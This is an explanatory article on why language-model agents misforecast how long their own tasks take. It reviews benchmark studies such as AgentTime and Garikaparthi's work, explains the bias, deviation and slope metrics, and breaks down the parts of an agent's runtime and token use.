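# Why language models misjudge how long their own tasks will take, and what outdated pretraining data has to do with it

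## Runtime forecasts and how their errors are measured

A runtime forecast is a language model's estimate of how long a task will take it, made before it starts. Current models tend to forecast too long, often several times the actual duration, and many of their forecasts would be about right for a person doing the same task. The proposed explanations are that a model has no internal clock, that its training text records how long people take, and that this text ends some time before the model's release, so any AI systems it describes are older ones. How much each contributes is partly unsettled.

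The developer subaud describes a typical case in *Claude Code in a Crunch* (2026). Subaud asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build a small program that shortens web addresses. The agent estimated 25 to 30 minutes. It finished in 110 seconds, and in 63 seconds on a second run, so the estimate was roughly 14 to 29 times the actual runtime.

This was an informal test with three small programs and a dozen timed runs. Subaud summarizes the errors as 5 to 20 times, but the published timings give a wider range, from about 2 to nearly 29 times. The estimates barely changed, staying between 25 and 45 minutes, while the runs took between one and twelve minutes. One user's account, which is not a measurement, suggests that larger jobs can produce larger gaps. Stark (2026), in *Quick Tip*, describes Claude Code proposing a coding phase of 6 to 8 hours and finishing it in about 10 minutes.

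### Tokens, agents and harnesses

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often only part of a word. It produces them one at a time, computing each from the text so far, and that text doesn't determine how many seconds a token takes. Garikaparthi (2026) writes in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* that the model "observes tokens, not elapsed time." In the paper's example, the same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on an A100, a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through an online service with network delay, and 20 seconds on a consumer graphics card running a compressed version of the model.

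An agent is a model that works in many steps and uses tools, together with the software that runs it, called the harness. Claude Code is Anthropic's harness for coding work, and Codex is OpenAI's. The harness passes the task to the model, which writes text that may include a request to run a command or open a file. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text, and returns everything to the model. This loop repeats until the model gives its final answer without requesting a tool. Runtime is the wall-clock time from the start of this process to the end, including the time spent writing text, waiting for programs to finish, and any network delay. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) therefore evaluates the model and its harness together. It is a benchmark of 222 tasks that tests how well agents judge and control their runtime.

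A model can pick up ideas about duration at two points in its training. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, most of it by people and about people. This text commonly includes statements like an engineer's recollection that a database migration took two weeks. It doesn't include the model's own speed, because the model did not exist when the text was written. Developers then train the model on tasks, which it attempts, often with tools, and the training strengthens whatever led to good results. At this stage the model also reads the output of real programs, such as a line reporting that a test run finished in 2.34 seconds.

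This later training may plausibly teach models something about time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that timestamped tool calls may help agents learn how long tools usually take, but they add that their experiments cannot separate this effect from the agents' assumptions about generation speed. Garikaparthi emphasizes that people learn to judge durations by acting, waiting and seeing how long things took, and that pretraining on text offers no such practice.

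### Human time, model time and success

How long a task takes a person, how long it takes a model, and whether the model can do it at all are separate questions. People often confuse them, and models seem to as well. In *Implementation timeline accuracy*, a discussion among users of the coding service Replit, one user describes telling the agent that it was an AI developer and should give a better estimate. The agent replied that it had been "estimating for a human developer", gave a new estimate in minutes, and finished in half that time. The reply is weak evidence of where the first estimate came from, since the user had just supplied the explanation, but the exchange does show that a model asked how long a task will take can answer with either a person's time or its own.

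The best-known figures in this area describe models in terms of human time. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, publishes a "time horizon" for each model it tests. METR first works out how long each of its software tasks takes a skilled professional, usually by paying people to do the task and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating its chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. The calculation does not use the agent's own runtime.

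METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the horizon as "a measure of the difficulty of a task", not the length of time an agent can act autonomously. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. METR attributes much of this speed to agents taking fewer actions, because they often write code in one go and have less to look up, and part of it to faster coding. It gives no exact runtimes because these vary greatly with the company serving the model and the agent's setup.

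Press coverage can obscure the distinction between a model's time horizon and its runtime. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a late-2025 horizon of about 4 hours and 49 minutes and explained it as how long a task can be while a model still solves it. A reader could easily conclude that the model works for five hours. Horizons have grown quickly since then, but a longer horizon does not necessarily mean that the model runs for longer.

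Time saved is a different measure from runtime. METR (2026) examined 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared these estimates with the time the staff spent working with the agent. The estimated time savings were a factor of about 1.5 to 13. The staff's working time can differ from the agent's runtime. Someone who supervises two one-hour runs side by side spends half an hour per task, while each agent still takes an hour.

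A model's time horizon only roughly predicts whether it can do a particular task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third, and has mixed results on the rest.

Failed runs can distort the measured error of runtime forecasts. Researchers usually ask how long the agent will take to complete the task, but they time the run until the agent stops, whether or not it has finished. If an agent gives up halfway, its forecast will look too long even if it would have been about right for the completed task. I expect this to inflate the apparent error most on hard tasks.

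### Bias, deviation and slope

Scoring a forecast requires a runtime that the forecast has not influenced. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ask the agent how many minutes a task will take, then give it the same task in a separate session, with no time limit and no request to work for a set period. A timer outside the agent's working environment measures the time from when the task arrives to when the session ends, which they call the natural runtime. In an earlier version, they asked for the forecast at the start of the run, but they dropped this design because the question might change how long the agent works. Garikaparthi uses a simpler procedure, asking for an estimate in seconds and then measuring the time from the request to the end of the response. Both studies also collect retrospective estimates of the runtime, which the model gives after finishing.

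The natural measure of error is the ratio of forecast to actual runtime. Runtimes range from seconds to many hours, so a few long tasks would dominate an average of errors in minutes.

Bias is the typical ratio of forecast to runtime. A bias above 1 means forecasts are typically too long, and below 1 too short. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko use the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* tasks' ratios. If one forecast is five times too long and another is five times too short, their ratios are 5 and 0.2, and the geometric mean is 1. An ordinary average would be 2.6, which would look like a strong tendency to overestimate. Garikaparthi reports the median ratio, which serves the same purpose.

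Deviation is the typical factor by which a forecast misses in either direction. For each task, the larger of the forecast and the runtime is divided by the smaller, and deviation is the geometric mean of these ratios. A perfect forecaster scores 1. Deviation equals bias if every forecast is too long, but the two differ when some forecasts are too long and others too short.

Neither number shows whether the forecaster can tell a long task from a short one. For that, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fit a straight line on logarithmic scales:

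$$\log(\text{forecast}) = a + b\,\log(\text{runtime}) + \text{error}$$

The slope *b*, called the compression exponent, measures how strongly forecasts grow with runtime. If *b* is 0, the fitted forecast is the same for every task. If *b* is 1, the forecast is proportional to runtime, so a task that takes 25 times as long gets a forecast 25 times as long. If *b* is 0.5, the forecast for that task is only 5 times as long.

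Suppose three tasks take 2, 10 and 50 minutes, and two forecasters have to predict them.

| Runtime | Forecaster A | A's ratio | Forecaster B | B's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 min | 6 min | 3 | 10 min | 5 |
| 10 min | 30 min | 3 | 10 min | 1 |
| 50 min | 150 min | 3 | 10 min | 0.2 |

Forecaster A has a bias of 3, a deviation of 3 and a slope of 1. Forecaster B gives the same answer every time, so its slope is 0. B's ratios multiply to 1, so its bias is 1, which is perfect. B's forecasts are off by factors of 5, 1 and 5, so its deviation is the cube root of 25, or about 2.9.

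B scores far better than A on bias, and the two are nearly level on deviation, but A's forecasts are much more useful. Dividing A's answers by 3 makes them exactly right. No such correction helps B, which is already unbiased but answers 10 minutes whatever the task. B's good bias score also depends on which tasks came up. On tasks of 20, 100 and 500 minutes, the same answer would have a bias of 0.1.

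A slope of 1 does not guarantee accuracy either, as A shows. Perfect forecasts also require the intercept *a* and the error term to be zero.

Garikaparthi reports the correlation between estimates and runtimes rather than fitting a slope. Correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, whatever its steepness. A forecaster who answered 9.2, 10 and 14 minutes for the three tasks above would have a perfect correlation of 1 but a slope of only about 0.13. Forecasts can therefore correlate highly with runtimes even if they hardly change from task to task.

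Some of the error in any of these measures comes from variation between runs. In subaud's test, the same program given the same instructions took 103 seconds in one run and 720 in another. Even a forecaster who knew the typical runtime exactly would miss individual runs by a wide margin.

Two real agents made forecasts much like Forecaster B's. In a preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had Anthropic's Opus 4.8, in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in Codex, rebuild existing programs from scratch. Both tended to guess around an hour and a half whatever the program, with slopes of 0.24 and 0.19. Opus 4.8's forecasts averaged 99 minutes against runtimes averaging 85, while GPT-5.5's averaged 72 minutes against 17.5, about four times too long. Opus 4.8 looked better calibrated because its runs happened to last about as long as its usual guess. On its runs of under 25 minutes, it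 overestimated about as badly as GPT-5.5 did.

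## How far models' forecasts miss

Subaud's three small programs suggest that a coding agent can overestimate its runtime many times over, but three programs are too few to show how typical such errors are. Most of the evidence comes from two larger studies. In March 2026, Garikaparthi asked four models to forecast their runtimes on tasks that take seconds, and the typical forecast ranged from about half the actual runtime to six times as long, depending on the model. In October, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave newer agents tasks lasting from under a minute to several hours. Those agents also overestimated, but by less, and they gave much longer forecasts for longer tasks.

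### Short tasks answered in one response

Garikaparthi's 68 tasks include writing and debugging code, summarizing documents, solving word problems, composing stories and answering factual questions. The easiest is to write a program that prints "hello world", and one of the hardest is to write a regular-expression engine, which searches text for patterns. Each model has no tools and writes a single response, which takes between 1 and 90 seconds depending on the model and task. The study used OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o over the internet and ran two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, on local A100 chips.

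Before each task, the model received a description of it and the question "How long will it take you to complete this?" The prompt specified that the answer should be a number and a unit, and gave "30 seconds" and "2 minutes" as examples.

| Model | Median ratio of forecast to runtime | Mean ratio | Correlation | Correlation on log scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 7.03 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
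| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 4.41 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | 1.48 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 2.66 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The paper's headline figure, an overestimate of 4 to 7 times, applies only to the two OpenAI models. The open models typically underestimated their runtime, and their mean ratios are above 1 only because a few very long forecasts raise the average. The paper's appendix gives slightly different correlations for the open models, −0.13 and 0.03, but in both sets of figures their forecasts had no detectable relation to runtime.

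OLMo3-7B overestimated how long easier tasks would take and underestimated harder ones. Its forecasts were 1.15 times the actual runtime on trivial tasks, 1.79 times on easy, 0.87 on medium, 0.69 on hard and 0.39 on very hard tasks. Garikaparthi suggests that the model anchors on the task description. A simpler possibility is that, like Forecaster B, it gives similar forecasts whatever the task. The study capped the open models' responses at 2,048 tokens. Responses that hit the cap take roughly the same time, so there is less variation in runtime to predict.

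GPT-5 and GPT-4o often forecast tens of seconds or minutes for tasks that took less than ten seconds. The examples in the prompt may have encouraged this. GPT-4o's tasks took about 8 seconds and GPT-5's about 19, so even the shorter example, 30 seconds, was too long for a typical task. The open models saw the same examples but could take much longer to respond, so a similar forecast would have given them a lower ratio of forecast to actual time. The study has no version of the prompt without the examples, so the size of any effect from them is unknown.

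Garikaparthi also varied how much GPT-5 reasoned before it answered. The median ratio of forecast to actual runtime was 7.78 at the minimal setting, 8.87 at low, 6.05 at medium and 3.78 at high. The paper attributes the drop at medium and high to longer runtimes rather than better forecasting. More reasoning means more tokens, so the actual runtime rose towards a forecast that was already too long.

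Qwen3-8B already underestimated its runtimes, and its optional thinking mode made this worse for the same reason. The mode produced three to five times as many tokens, and the median ratio of forecast to runtime fell from 0.78 to 0.59. But the correlation between forecasts and runtimes rose to 0.44, so the model got better at telling long tasks from short ones.

### Which of two tasks takes longer

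A model that misjudges its own speed might still correctly predict which of two tasks will take it longer. Garikaparthi tested this by showing a model two tasks and asking which would take "YOU (the AI) longer to complete". On randomly chosen pairs, where one task often took two to four times as long as the other, the models were right nearly every time. Garikaparthi sets this result aside as too easy, since a rule like "code takes longer than summaries" would often be enough.

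The main test therefore used 26 harder pairs. Five pairs had runtimes within 5% of each other, and ten matched different kinds of task with similar runtimes. In the remaining eleven, which the paper calls counter-intuitive, the task with the harder label finished sooner. For example, a coding task labelled hard took 9.4 seconds, while a logic puzzle labelled medium took 10.1. The harder-labelled tasks generally required a more constrained answer, while the easier ones let the model write at length.

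Across all 26 pairs, the four models scored between 46% and 58%, about the same as guessing. On the 11 counter-intuitive pairs, GPT-5 was right on only 2, GPT-4o on 6, and each open model on 5. Garikaparthi concludes that GPT-5 judges duration by apparent difficulty, and so goes wrong when the harder-looking task takes less time.

That explanation is plausible, but eleven pairs are weak evidence for it. A model guessing at random would score 2 or lower about 3.3% of the time, which is the significance level the paper reports. But four models took the test, and the chance that at least one of four random guessers would score that low is about one in eight. Four of the eleven pairs are also close to ties, with runtimes that differ by less than 8%. One of these has runtimes of 8.3 and 8.4 seconds. Another lists 3.85 seconds for the harder task and 3.72 for the easier one, although the harder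 task should be faster in a counter-intuitive pair. The paper includes it because the harder task finished first in most of six runs.

How the pairs were selected matters even more than the sample size. These pairs were chosen because a sensible rule fails on them, so a poor score shows that GPT-5 probably uses such a rule, but not how often the rule fails in ordinary use. The random pairs are better evidence of that, and the models did very well on them. The paper's statement that relative ordering "fares no better" than absolute estimates holds only for the difficult pairs.

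### Six tasks with tools

Garikaparthi also gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o six multi-step tasks, such as building a web page, debugging a project with several files and writing a set of tests. Both models ran as ReAct agents, which alternate between reasoning in text and calling a tool. They could run shell commands, execute Python code and edit files.

GPT-5 completed all six tasks in 41 to 75 seconds each. Its forecasts were 5.9 to 9.5 times the actual runtime on five tasks and 26 times the runtime on the test-writing task. These ratios imply forecasts of roughly 4 to 25 minutes for work that took about one minute.

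GPT-4o completed only two of its six tasks, in 8 and 12 seconds, after forecasts that were 11 and 15 times too long. The other four runs lasted 609, 611, 615 and 616 seconds, which suggests that a ten-minute limit ended them. If so, the forecasts for those runs, which were much closer at 0.4 to 2.0 times the runtime, are being compared with the limit rather than with the time the tasks needed. An overestimate can look about right when an agent is stuck until a limit stops it.

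The paper summarizes the error on these tasks as 5 to 10 times, which fits five of GPT-5's six runs but not GPT-4o's. Six tasks are enough to show that giving a model tools doesn't automatically fix its forecasts, but too few to establish how large the error usually is.

### AgentTime's 222 tasks

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko drew AgentTime's 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks. The shortest are multiple-choice science questions. Others involve researching something on the web, editing slides, operating a desktop computer, fixing software or reproducing a research paper. The longest include training a small language model.

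The main experiment tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, all at their maximum reasoning effort. Each agent received the question "How long will it take you to complete this task", followed by the task, and had to answer with a number of minutes. The natural runtime came from a separate session. Sol and Astra gave a number for every task. Fable 5.1 gave 216 numbers, two of them zeros.

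| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that were too high | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median runtime | 6 min | 10 min | 13 min |
| Deviation | 3.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Bias | about 3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Slope | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| 95% interval for the slope | 0.78 to 1.01 | 0.97 to 1.29 | 0.78 to 0.99 |

All three agents overestimated how long their own tasks would take more often than they underestimated it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko contrast this with people, who tend to underestimate.

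The agents' median forecasts are identical at 15 minutes, but the slopes show that they forecast longer times for longer tasks. At a slope of 0.89, a task that takes 25 times as long gets a forecast about 18 times as long. At Astra's slope of 1.12, the forecast is about 37 times as long. Individual forecasts varied widely, and Astra's reached 80 hours.

Sol's forecasts have the largest error but are the easiest to correct. On average they are about three times the actual time, and this ratio is fairly steady across short and long tasks, so dividing them by 3 should remove much of the error.

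The same correction does little for Fable 5.1 or Astra. Fable 5.1's bias is only 1.3, but its forecasts typically miss by a factor of 2.6, because some are much too long and others much too short. If it forecasts 15 minutes, a typical miss would be a run of about 6 minutes or about 39. Dividing every forecast by 1.3 can improve any single one by a factor of 1.3 at most, so the typical miss would still be at least a factor of 2. Astra's typical miss after the same correction would also be at least about a factor of 2.

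Some of this scatter is variation between runs of the same task. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko did not repeat the runs to measure it, so the best achievable deviation is unknown. Forecasting is a separate skill from keeping to a requested time. When asked to work for a set period, Astra typically came within a factor of 1.18, but its predictions of its own runtime were typically off by a factor of 2.9.

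Many AgentTime tasks are hard, but agents giving up early can't be the main reason for the overestimates in an earlier round of the project, described in the post *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*. That round tested Fable 5 and Sol on 235 tasks. Fable 5's forecasts were about 3 times too long, and Sol's were about 7 times too long. Counting only runs that scored at least 95% did not reduce the error. Fable 5's forecasts were 3.1 times too long on 124 successful runs, and Sol's were 9.9 times too long on 136. Sol's ratio may have risen because agents succeed more often on short tasks, where their overestimates are largest.

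Sol's bias was about 7 in that earlier round and about 3 in the paper. The paper's figure is the better one to use because it comes from the finished benchmark, but the gap shows how much a bias figure can depend on the choice of tasks. Questions from GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam made up a third of the earlier suite and less than a quarter of the final one. Agents answer most of these questions quickly, so a suite with more of them will tend to produce a higher bias. The different mix of tasks probably explains part of the change, although neither publication tests this.

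The preliminary results for Fable 5 and Sol show the pattern of larger errors on shorter tasks. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko split each agent's tasks into four groups by runtime. Forecasts were furthest above the actual runtime in the groups with short runs and came closer to it in the group with the longest. According to *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, forecasts matched actual runtimes only at around the multi-hour scale.

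Sorting by runtime exaggerates this pattern somewhat, because runs that happened to finish quickly end up in the shortest group, and their forecasts look too long. The pattern is milder in the final results, where a slope of 0.89 means that the ratio of forecast to runtime is about 40% lower on a 100-minute task than on a 1-minute task.

### Rebuilding programs from scratch

Slopes near 1 seem hard to reconcile with the slopes of 0.24 and 0.19 from the preliminary study, in which Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 guessed around an hour and a half regardless of the program. That study used ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks. In each task, the agent gets a compiled program and its documentation, and has to write its own version from scratch without internet access. It can run the program but can't read its source code. The agents in that study still gave their forecasts at the start of the run itself.

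Opus 4.8's forecasts came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual runtime on 64% of tasks, while GPT-5.5's did so on only 1%. This gap reflects their runtimes, which ranged from 10 to 177 minutes for Opus 4.8 but never exceeded 38 minutes for GPT-5.5. Judged only by its bias of 1.16, Opus 4.8 would look better calibrated than any of the three newer agents in the main experiment.

Part of the difference between the ProgramBench slopes and the later ones is statistical. Variation between runs lowers the slope even for a forecaster that knows every task's typical runtime exactly. On logarithmic scales, the expected slope for this ideal forecaster is

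$$b = \frac{V_{\text{tasks}}}{V_{\text{tasks}} + V_{\text{runs}}}$$

where *V*<sub>tasks</sub> is the variance of typical runtimes from task to task, and *V*<sub>runs</sub> is the variance between repeated runs of the same task. If the two are equal, even this forecaster gets a slope of only 0.5. If the tasks vary nine times as much as the runs, it gets 0.9. AgentTime ranges from quick questions to projects that take hours, so differences between tasks should dominate. ProgramBench contains one kind of task with a narrower spread of runtimes, which pushes the slope down.

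This can't be the whole explanation, because chance variation in runtimes doesn't make the forecasts cluster around one number. Most likely, agents distinguish between kinds of task, such as answering a question and rebuilding a program, much better than they distinguish between two programs to rebuild. The published slopes for the newer agents cover the whole suite, so they don't show how well Sol, Astra or Fable 5.1 would forecast within a single kind of task. Some of the difference could also come from improvements in the models or from making the forecasts in separate sessions.

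Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also tested whether agents forecast badly because they know too little about the task. They collected ProgramBench forecasts from Opus 5 and Sol in separate sessions under three conditions. In the first, the agent saw only the task prompt. The second added any available documentation, and the third also added a working environment with tools, where the agent could try things out before answering. They repeated each forecast three times.

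The extra information did not consistently reduce the error for either agent. Sol was already overestimating, and it predicted even longer runtimes as it learned more. One possible reason is that documentation and experiments show how much work a program could involve, but Sol often stopped after about thirty minutes, almost regardless of the program. Opus 5 ran for a median of 93 minutes. To forecast accurately, Sol would have needed to know when it tends to stop, which it could not learn from the program's documentation.

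The harness makes little difference to what an agent forecasts. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* reports that Fable 5's ProgramBench forecasts stayed within 20% of each other in Claude Code and Codex. Sol's forecasts varied about 2.5 times as much from one repetition to the next, but the post found no real shift between harnesses there either. If a harness changes how long an agent runs, the forecast doesn't change with it, so the difference becomes forecast error.

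### Why the studies reach different conclusions

Garikaparthi's abstract opens with the claim that language models "cannot estimate how long their own tasks take." AgentTime's results don't support a claim that strong. Models may have improved, but comparing the two studies can't establish that, because no model appears in both and the studies differ in several other ways that affect the result.

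Task length is probably among the most important factors. A one-minute forecast for a ten-second answer is six times too long, but the same 50-second error would be small on most of AgentTime's tasks. Tool access alone seems less important, since GPT-5 had tools in the six agentic tasks and still overestimated by at least 5.9 times. Those runs were short, like the single responses.

Reasoning effort probably also affects how far forecasts miss. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran every agent at its maximum setting, which tends to lengthen runs and so narrow the gap when forecasts are too long. GPT-5's median ratio halved from the minimal setting to the high one, so the newer agents might well show a larger bias at the lower settings that many people use.

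The prompts also asked for different units. AgentTime requires an answer in minutes. If a question takes 20 seconds, an agent that rounds up to one minute gives an estimate three times too long, and an agent that rounds down answers zero, as Fable 5.1 did twice. Garikaparthi's prompt avoided this problem by asking for seconds, although the examples it gave may have distorted the estimates in another way.

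The results look further apart than they are because AgentTime gives slopes and Garikaparthi gives correlations. A rough conversion using AgentTime's sample sizes and interval widths puts the correlation on log scales at around 0.7 for each of its three agents, if the intervals are close to what ordinary regression would produce. GPT-5's correlation was 0.65, on tasks all shorter than two minutes. GPT-5, the older model, was therefore not much worse at telling long tasks from short ones, even though its forecasts were typically six times too long.

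The OpenAI and Anthropic models in these studies can usually tell that one job will take much longer than another, as the random pairs and AgentTime's slopes both indicate. A scheduler could use that information, but it could not safely use the forecasts as durations, because even Fable 5.1 typically misses by a factor of 2.6. Without thinking mode, the small open models' forecasts had no detectable relation to runtime. AgentTime includes no models of that kind, so its results don't show whether longer tasks or a full harness would help them.

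## What determines how long a run takes

To forecast its runtime, a model has to predict how much work it will do and how quickly. The amount of work varies even between runs of the same task, and the speed depends largely on the company that serves the model.

### The parts of a runtime

An agent spends its time writing tokens, waiting for each response to begin, running tools, and waiting for people or other agents. If these happen one after another, the runtime *T* is their sum:

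$$T = \frac{N}{v} + n\,d + T_{\text{tools}} + T_{\text{waiting}}$$

*N* is the number of tokens the model writes, including any reasoning hidden from the user, and *v* is its writing speed in tokens per second. *n* is the number of responses, and *d* is the delay before each one begins. The delay includes the time for network travel, any queue at the provider, and reading the input.

In a hypothetical run, a model writes 60,000 tokens over 50 responses, makes 50 tool calls, and never waits for anyone else.

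| Part | Amount | At 80 tokens a second | At 200 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 60,000 tokens | 12.5 min | 5 min |
| Tools | 50 calls of 6 seconds | 5 min | 5 min |
| Response delays | 50 delays of 1.2 seconds | 1 min | 1 min |
| Total | | 18.5 min | 11 min |

Writing 2.5 times as fast shortens this run by only about 40%, because the tools and delays still take 6 minutes. The percentage saved is even smaller when the tools are slow. If each tool call ran a one-minute test suite, the run would take 63.5 minutes at the lower speed and 56 at the higher one.

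Tool time depends largely on the task, since a test suite or a training job takes a certain time on a given machine. The number of tokens, responses and tool calls depends partly on how much the model reasons, how often it runs the tests and when it stops. The provider's hardware, the load on it and any faster setting the user has chosen determine the writing speed and much of the delay.

Waiting time depends on who the agent is waiting for. If the agent asks for permission to run a command and the user comes back 20 minutes later, the 18.5-minute run takes 38.5 minutes. Benchmarks usually leave out waiting time because the agent works alone. The formula gives too high a total when parts overlap. An agent can run several tools at once or hand pieces of work to other agents, and then the slowest piece determines how long that stage takes.

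The lower speed in the example is realistic. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that Fable 5.1 wrote about 80 tokens a second when answering exam questions. They note that runtime depends on serving speed, and that their own runs used a mix of subscriptions, direct access and OpenRouter, which passes requests on to model providers. Their natural runtimes therefore apply to the particular agents and connections they used. An estimate that got all the work in the example right but used the wrong one of the two speeds would still be off by a factor of 1.7.

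### How much work a task involves

Much of the evidence on how much work agents do comes from studies of tokens, which largely determine what users pay. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each task consists of a real problem reported in an open-source project and the project's code and tests. Every model attempted every task four times in the same harness, OpenHands. The models include Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. All eight are older than the agents in AgentTime's main experiment.

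Most of the tokens in these runs are ones the model reads, so token totals don't directly measure runtime. The harness returns the whole history each round, so the model rereads early text every time. If each round adds *g* tokens to the history, the model has read roughly *gn*²/2 tokens after *n* rounds. At 2,000 tokens per round, that is about 2.5 million tokens after 50 rounds and 10 million after 100. Doubling the number of rounds roughly doubles the runtime but quadruples the tokens read.

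Reading is also much faster than writing. A model processes many input tokens at once, and providers can store and reuse its computation on text it has already read. Two runs that differ greatly in total tokens may therefore differ much less in runtime.

Total tokens still show how unpredictable the work is. For each model, the largest of the four runs on a task used, on average, about twice as many tokens as the smallest. In extreme cases, runs of the same task differed by a factor of 30. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) also reports that token use can vary more than tenfold between runs of one task. Its data cover 11,712 runs by six models on 240 tasks, ranging from software repairs to questions about long documents.

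Forecasts can be fairly accurate despite the average twofold gap between the largest and smallest of four runs. If token use follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a forecaster who knew a task's typical use would miss individual runs by a factor of about 1.3. AgentTime's most accurate agent typically missed its runtime by a factor of 2.6. The comparison is rough, since the models and tasks differ and runtime also varies with tool speed and server load, but it suggests that ordinary variation between runs explains only a small part of the error in runtime forecasts. The rare run that takes many times longer than the others is probably impossible to predict from the task.

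Bai and colleagues found that in the more expensive runs of a task, the agent more often returned to the same files to view and edit them. This extra work often didn't help, as success rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off. Much of the variation may therefore come from wrong turns, which an agent cannot foresee from the task description.

Human judgements of difficulty are also a weak guide to how much work an agent will do. SWE-bench Verified includes experts' estimates of how long a professional developer would need for each task. These estimates had a rank correlation of 0.32 with token use (0 means no relation and 1 means the same order). Of the tasks expected to take less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task expected to take over an hour, and 11.1% of the tasks expected to take over an hour used fewer tokens than the average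 task expected to take less than 15 minutes. A model that ranked its own tasks by how long they would take a human would often get the order wrong.

### Predicting token use

Bai and colleagues also asked each model to predict its token use before starting. The agent could still inspect the code and run commands, but it had to produce an estimate instead of a fix. They prompted it to divide the task into stages and estimate separately how many tokens it would read and how many it would write. Each model made three predictions for each of the 500 tasks.

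The predictions were only weakly to moderately correlated with actual token use. The highest correlations were 0.39 for tokens written, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 0.38 for tokens read, from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. The tasks are all software repairs, which may partly explain the low correlations. Agents also struggled to tell one program from another when they forecast their runtimes on ProgramBench.

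All eight models tended to underestimate how many tokens they would read and write. The error was especially large for tokens read, where predictions stayed low even when the actual number reached the millions. This may be because a model adds up the files it expects to open but does not count rereading the same text in every round. The prompt contained a worked example that might have influenced the predictions, but the models still underestimated when Bai and colleagues removed it.

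Making a prediction can take a lot of work. GPT-5.2's predictions cost less than 6% as much as doing the task, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's cost 32% as much. Predictions from the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 cost more than twice as much as the task but were not the best. An agent that investigates as thoroughly as these older models before estimating its runtime could take longer to make the estimate than to do the task.

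Models are also too confident about their token use. Ouyang and colleagues asked models for a range that should contain the actual total 90% of the time. Ranges given at the start of a task contained it only 52.7% of the time.

Models may misjudge the length of a run as much from lack of information as from poor judgement. Ouyang and colleagues trained a separate program on records of earlier runs to predict token use. For GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, the program's predictions before the run began were off by an average of 144,000 tokens, compared with 152,000 for the agent's own. Because the specialised program was only slightly more accurate, the task and its files probably contain only part of the information needed to predict how much work will follow.

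### Estimates made during a run

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models estimate better once they have seen part of a run. They recorded complete runs by five models, then showed each model its own history up to each step and asked how much more it would need to finish. The model could give a range or say the task was impossible within the limit. In three of the four settings, the estimates were in tokens: a box-pushing puzzle called Sokoban, a search task and software repairs from SWE-bench. The fourth was a simulated warehouse business with limits on money, storage and time, where time meant simulated weeks rather than the agent's own runtime.

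The models received a summary of their use so far, but in all 20 combinations of model and setting, their ranges were still more often too low than too high. On the software repairs, the ranges they gave during successful runs contained the actual remaining use between 6.5% and 44.3% of the time, depending on the model.

Lin and colleagues' question format may have produced some of the underestimates, because a model was supposed to give a range only if it expected to finish within the stated limit. If the full run went over that limit, any range within it would be too low. Weaker models fail more often, so this could also help explain why they looked more optimistic. The format probably isn't the whole explanation, since models also underestimated in a pilot test that asked for a single number.

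BAGEN's main result matches that of Bai and colleagues, who also found that models underestimate how many tokens they will need. The two studies share three authors and both use SWE-bench, so they are not fully independent.

BAGEN and *TokenCast* report different results on whether predictions improve during a run, but they measured different things. Ouyang and colleagues found that the models' 90% ranges contained the total token use 52.7% of the time at the start of a run, and contained the remaining use 77.0% of the time once some calls had finished. Lin and colleagues tested whether models correctly predicted success within the limit, and found that later judgements were better for some models and worse for others. A model can get better at estimating the remaining tokens without getting better at recognising that a run will fail.

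The share of ranges that contained the right number isn't comparable either. Lin and colleagues told models to make their ranges as tight as possible and didn't ask for 90% certainty, so a lower share is to be expected, and the two sets of results can both be right.

### Too few tokens but too much time

Models in these studies usually underestimate how many tokens they will write, while models in the runtime studies usually overestimate how long they will take. This is odd, because writing fewer tokens should take less time. A model that made both errors on the same task would seem to be greatly underestimating its own speed.

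Suppose the model in the 18.5-minute example predicts that it will write 30,000 tokens, half the actual number, and take 55.5 minutes, three times the actual runtime. If its estimate correctly includes 6 minutes for tools and delays, 49.5 minutes are left for writing. That implies a speed of about 10 tokens a second, when the actual speed is 80.

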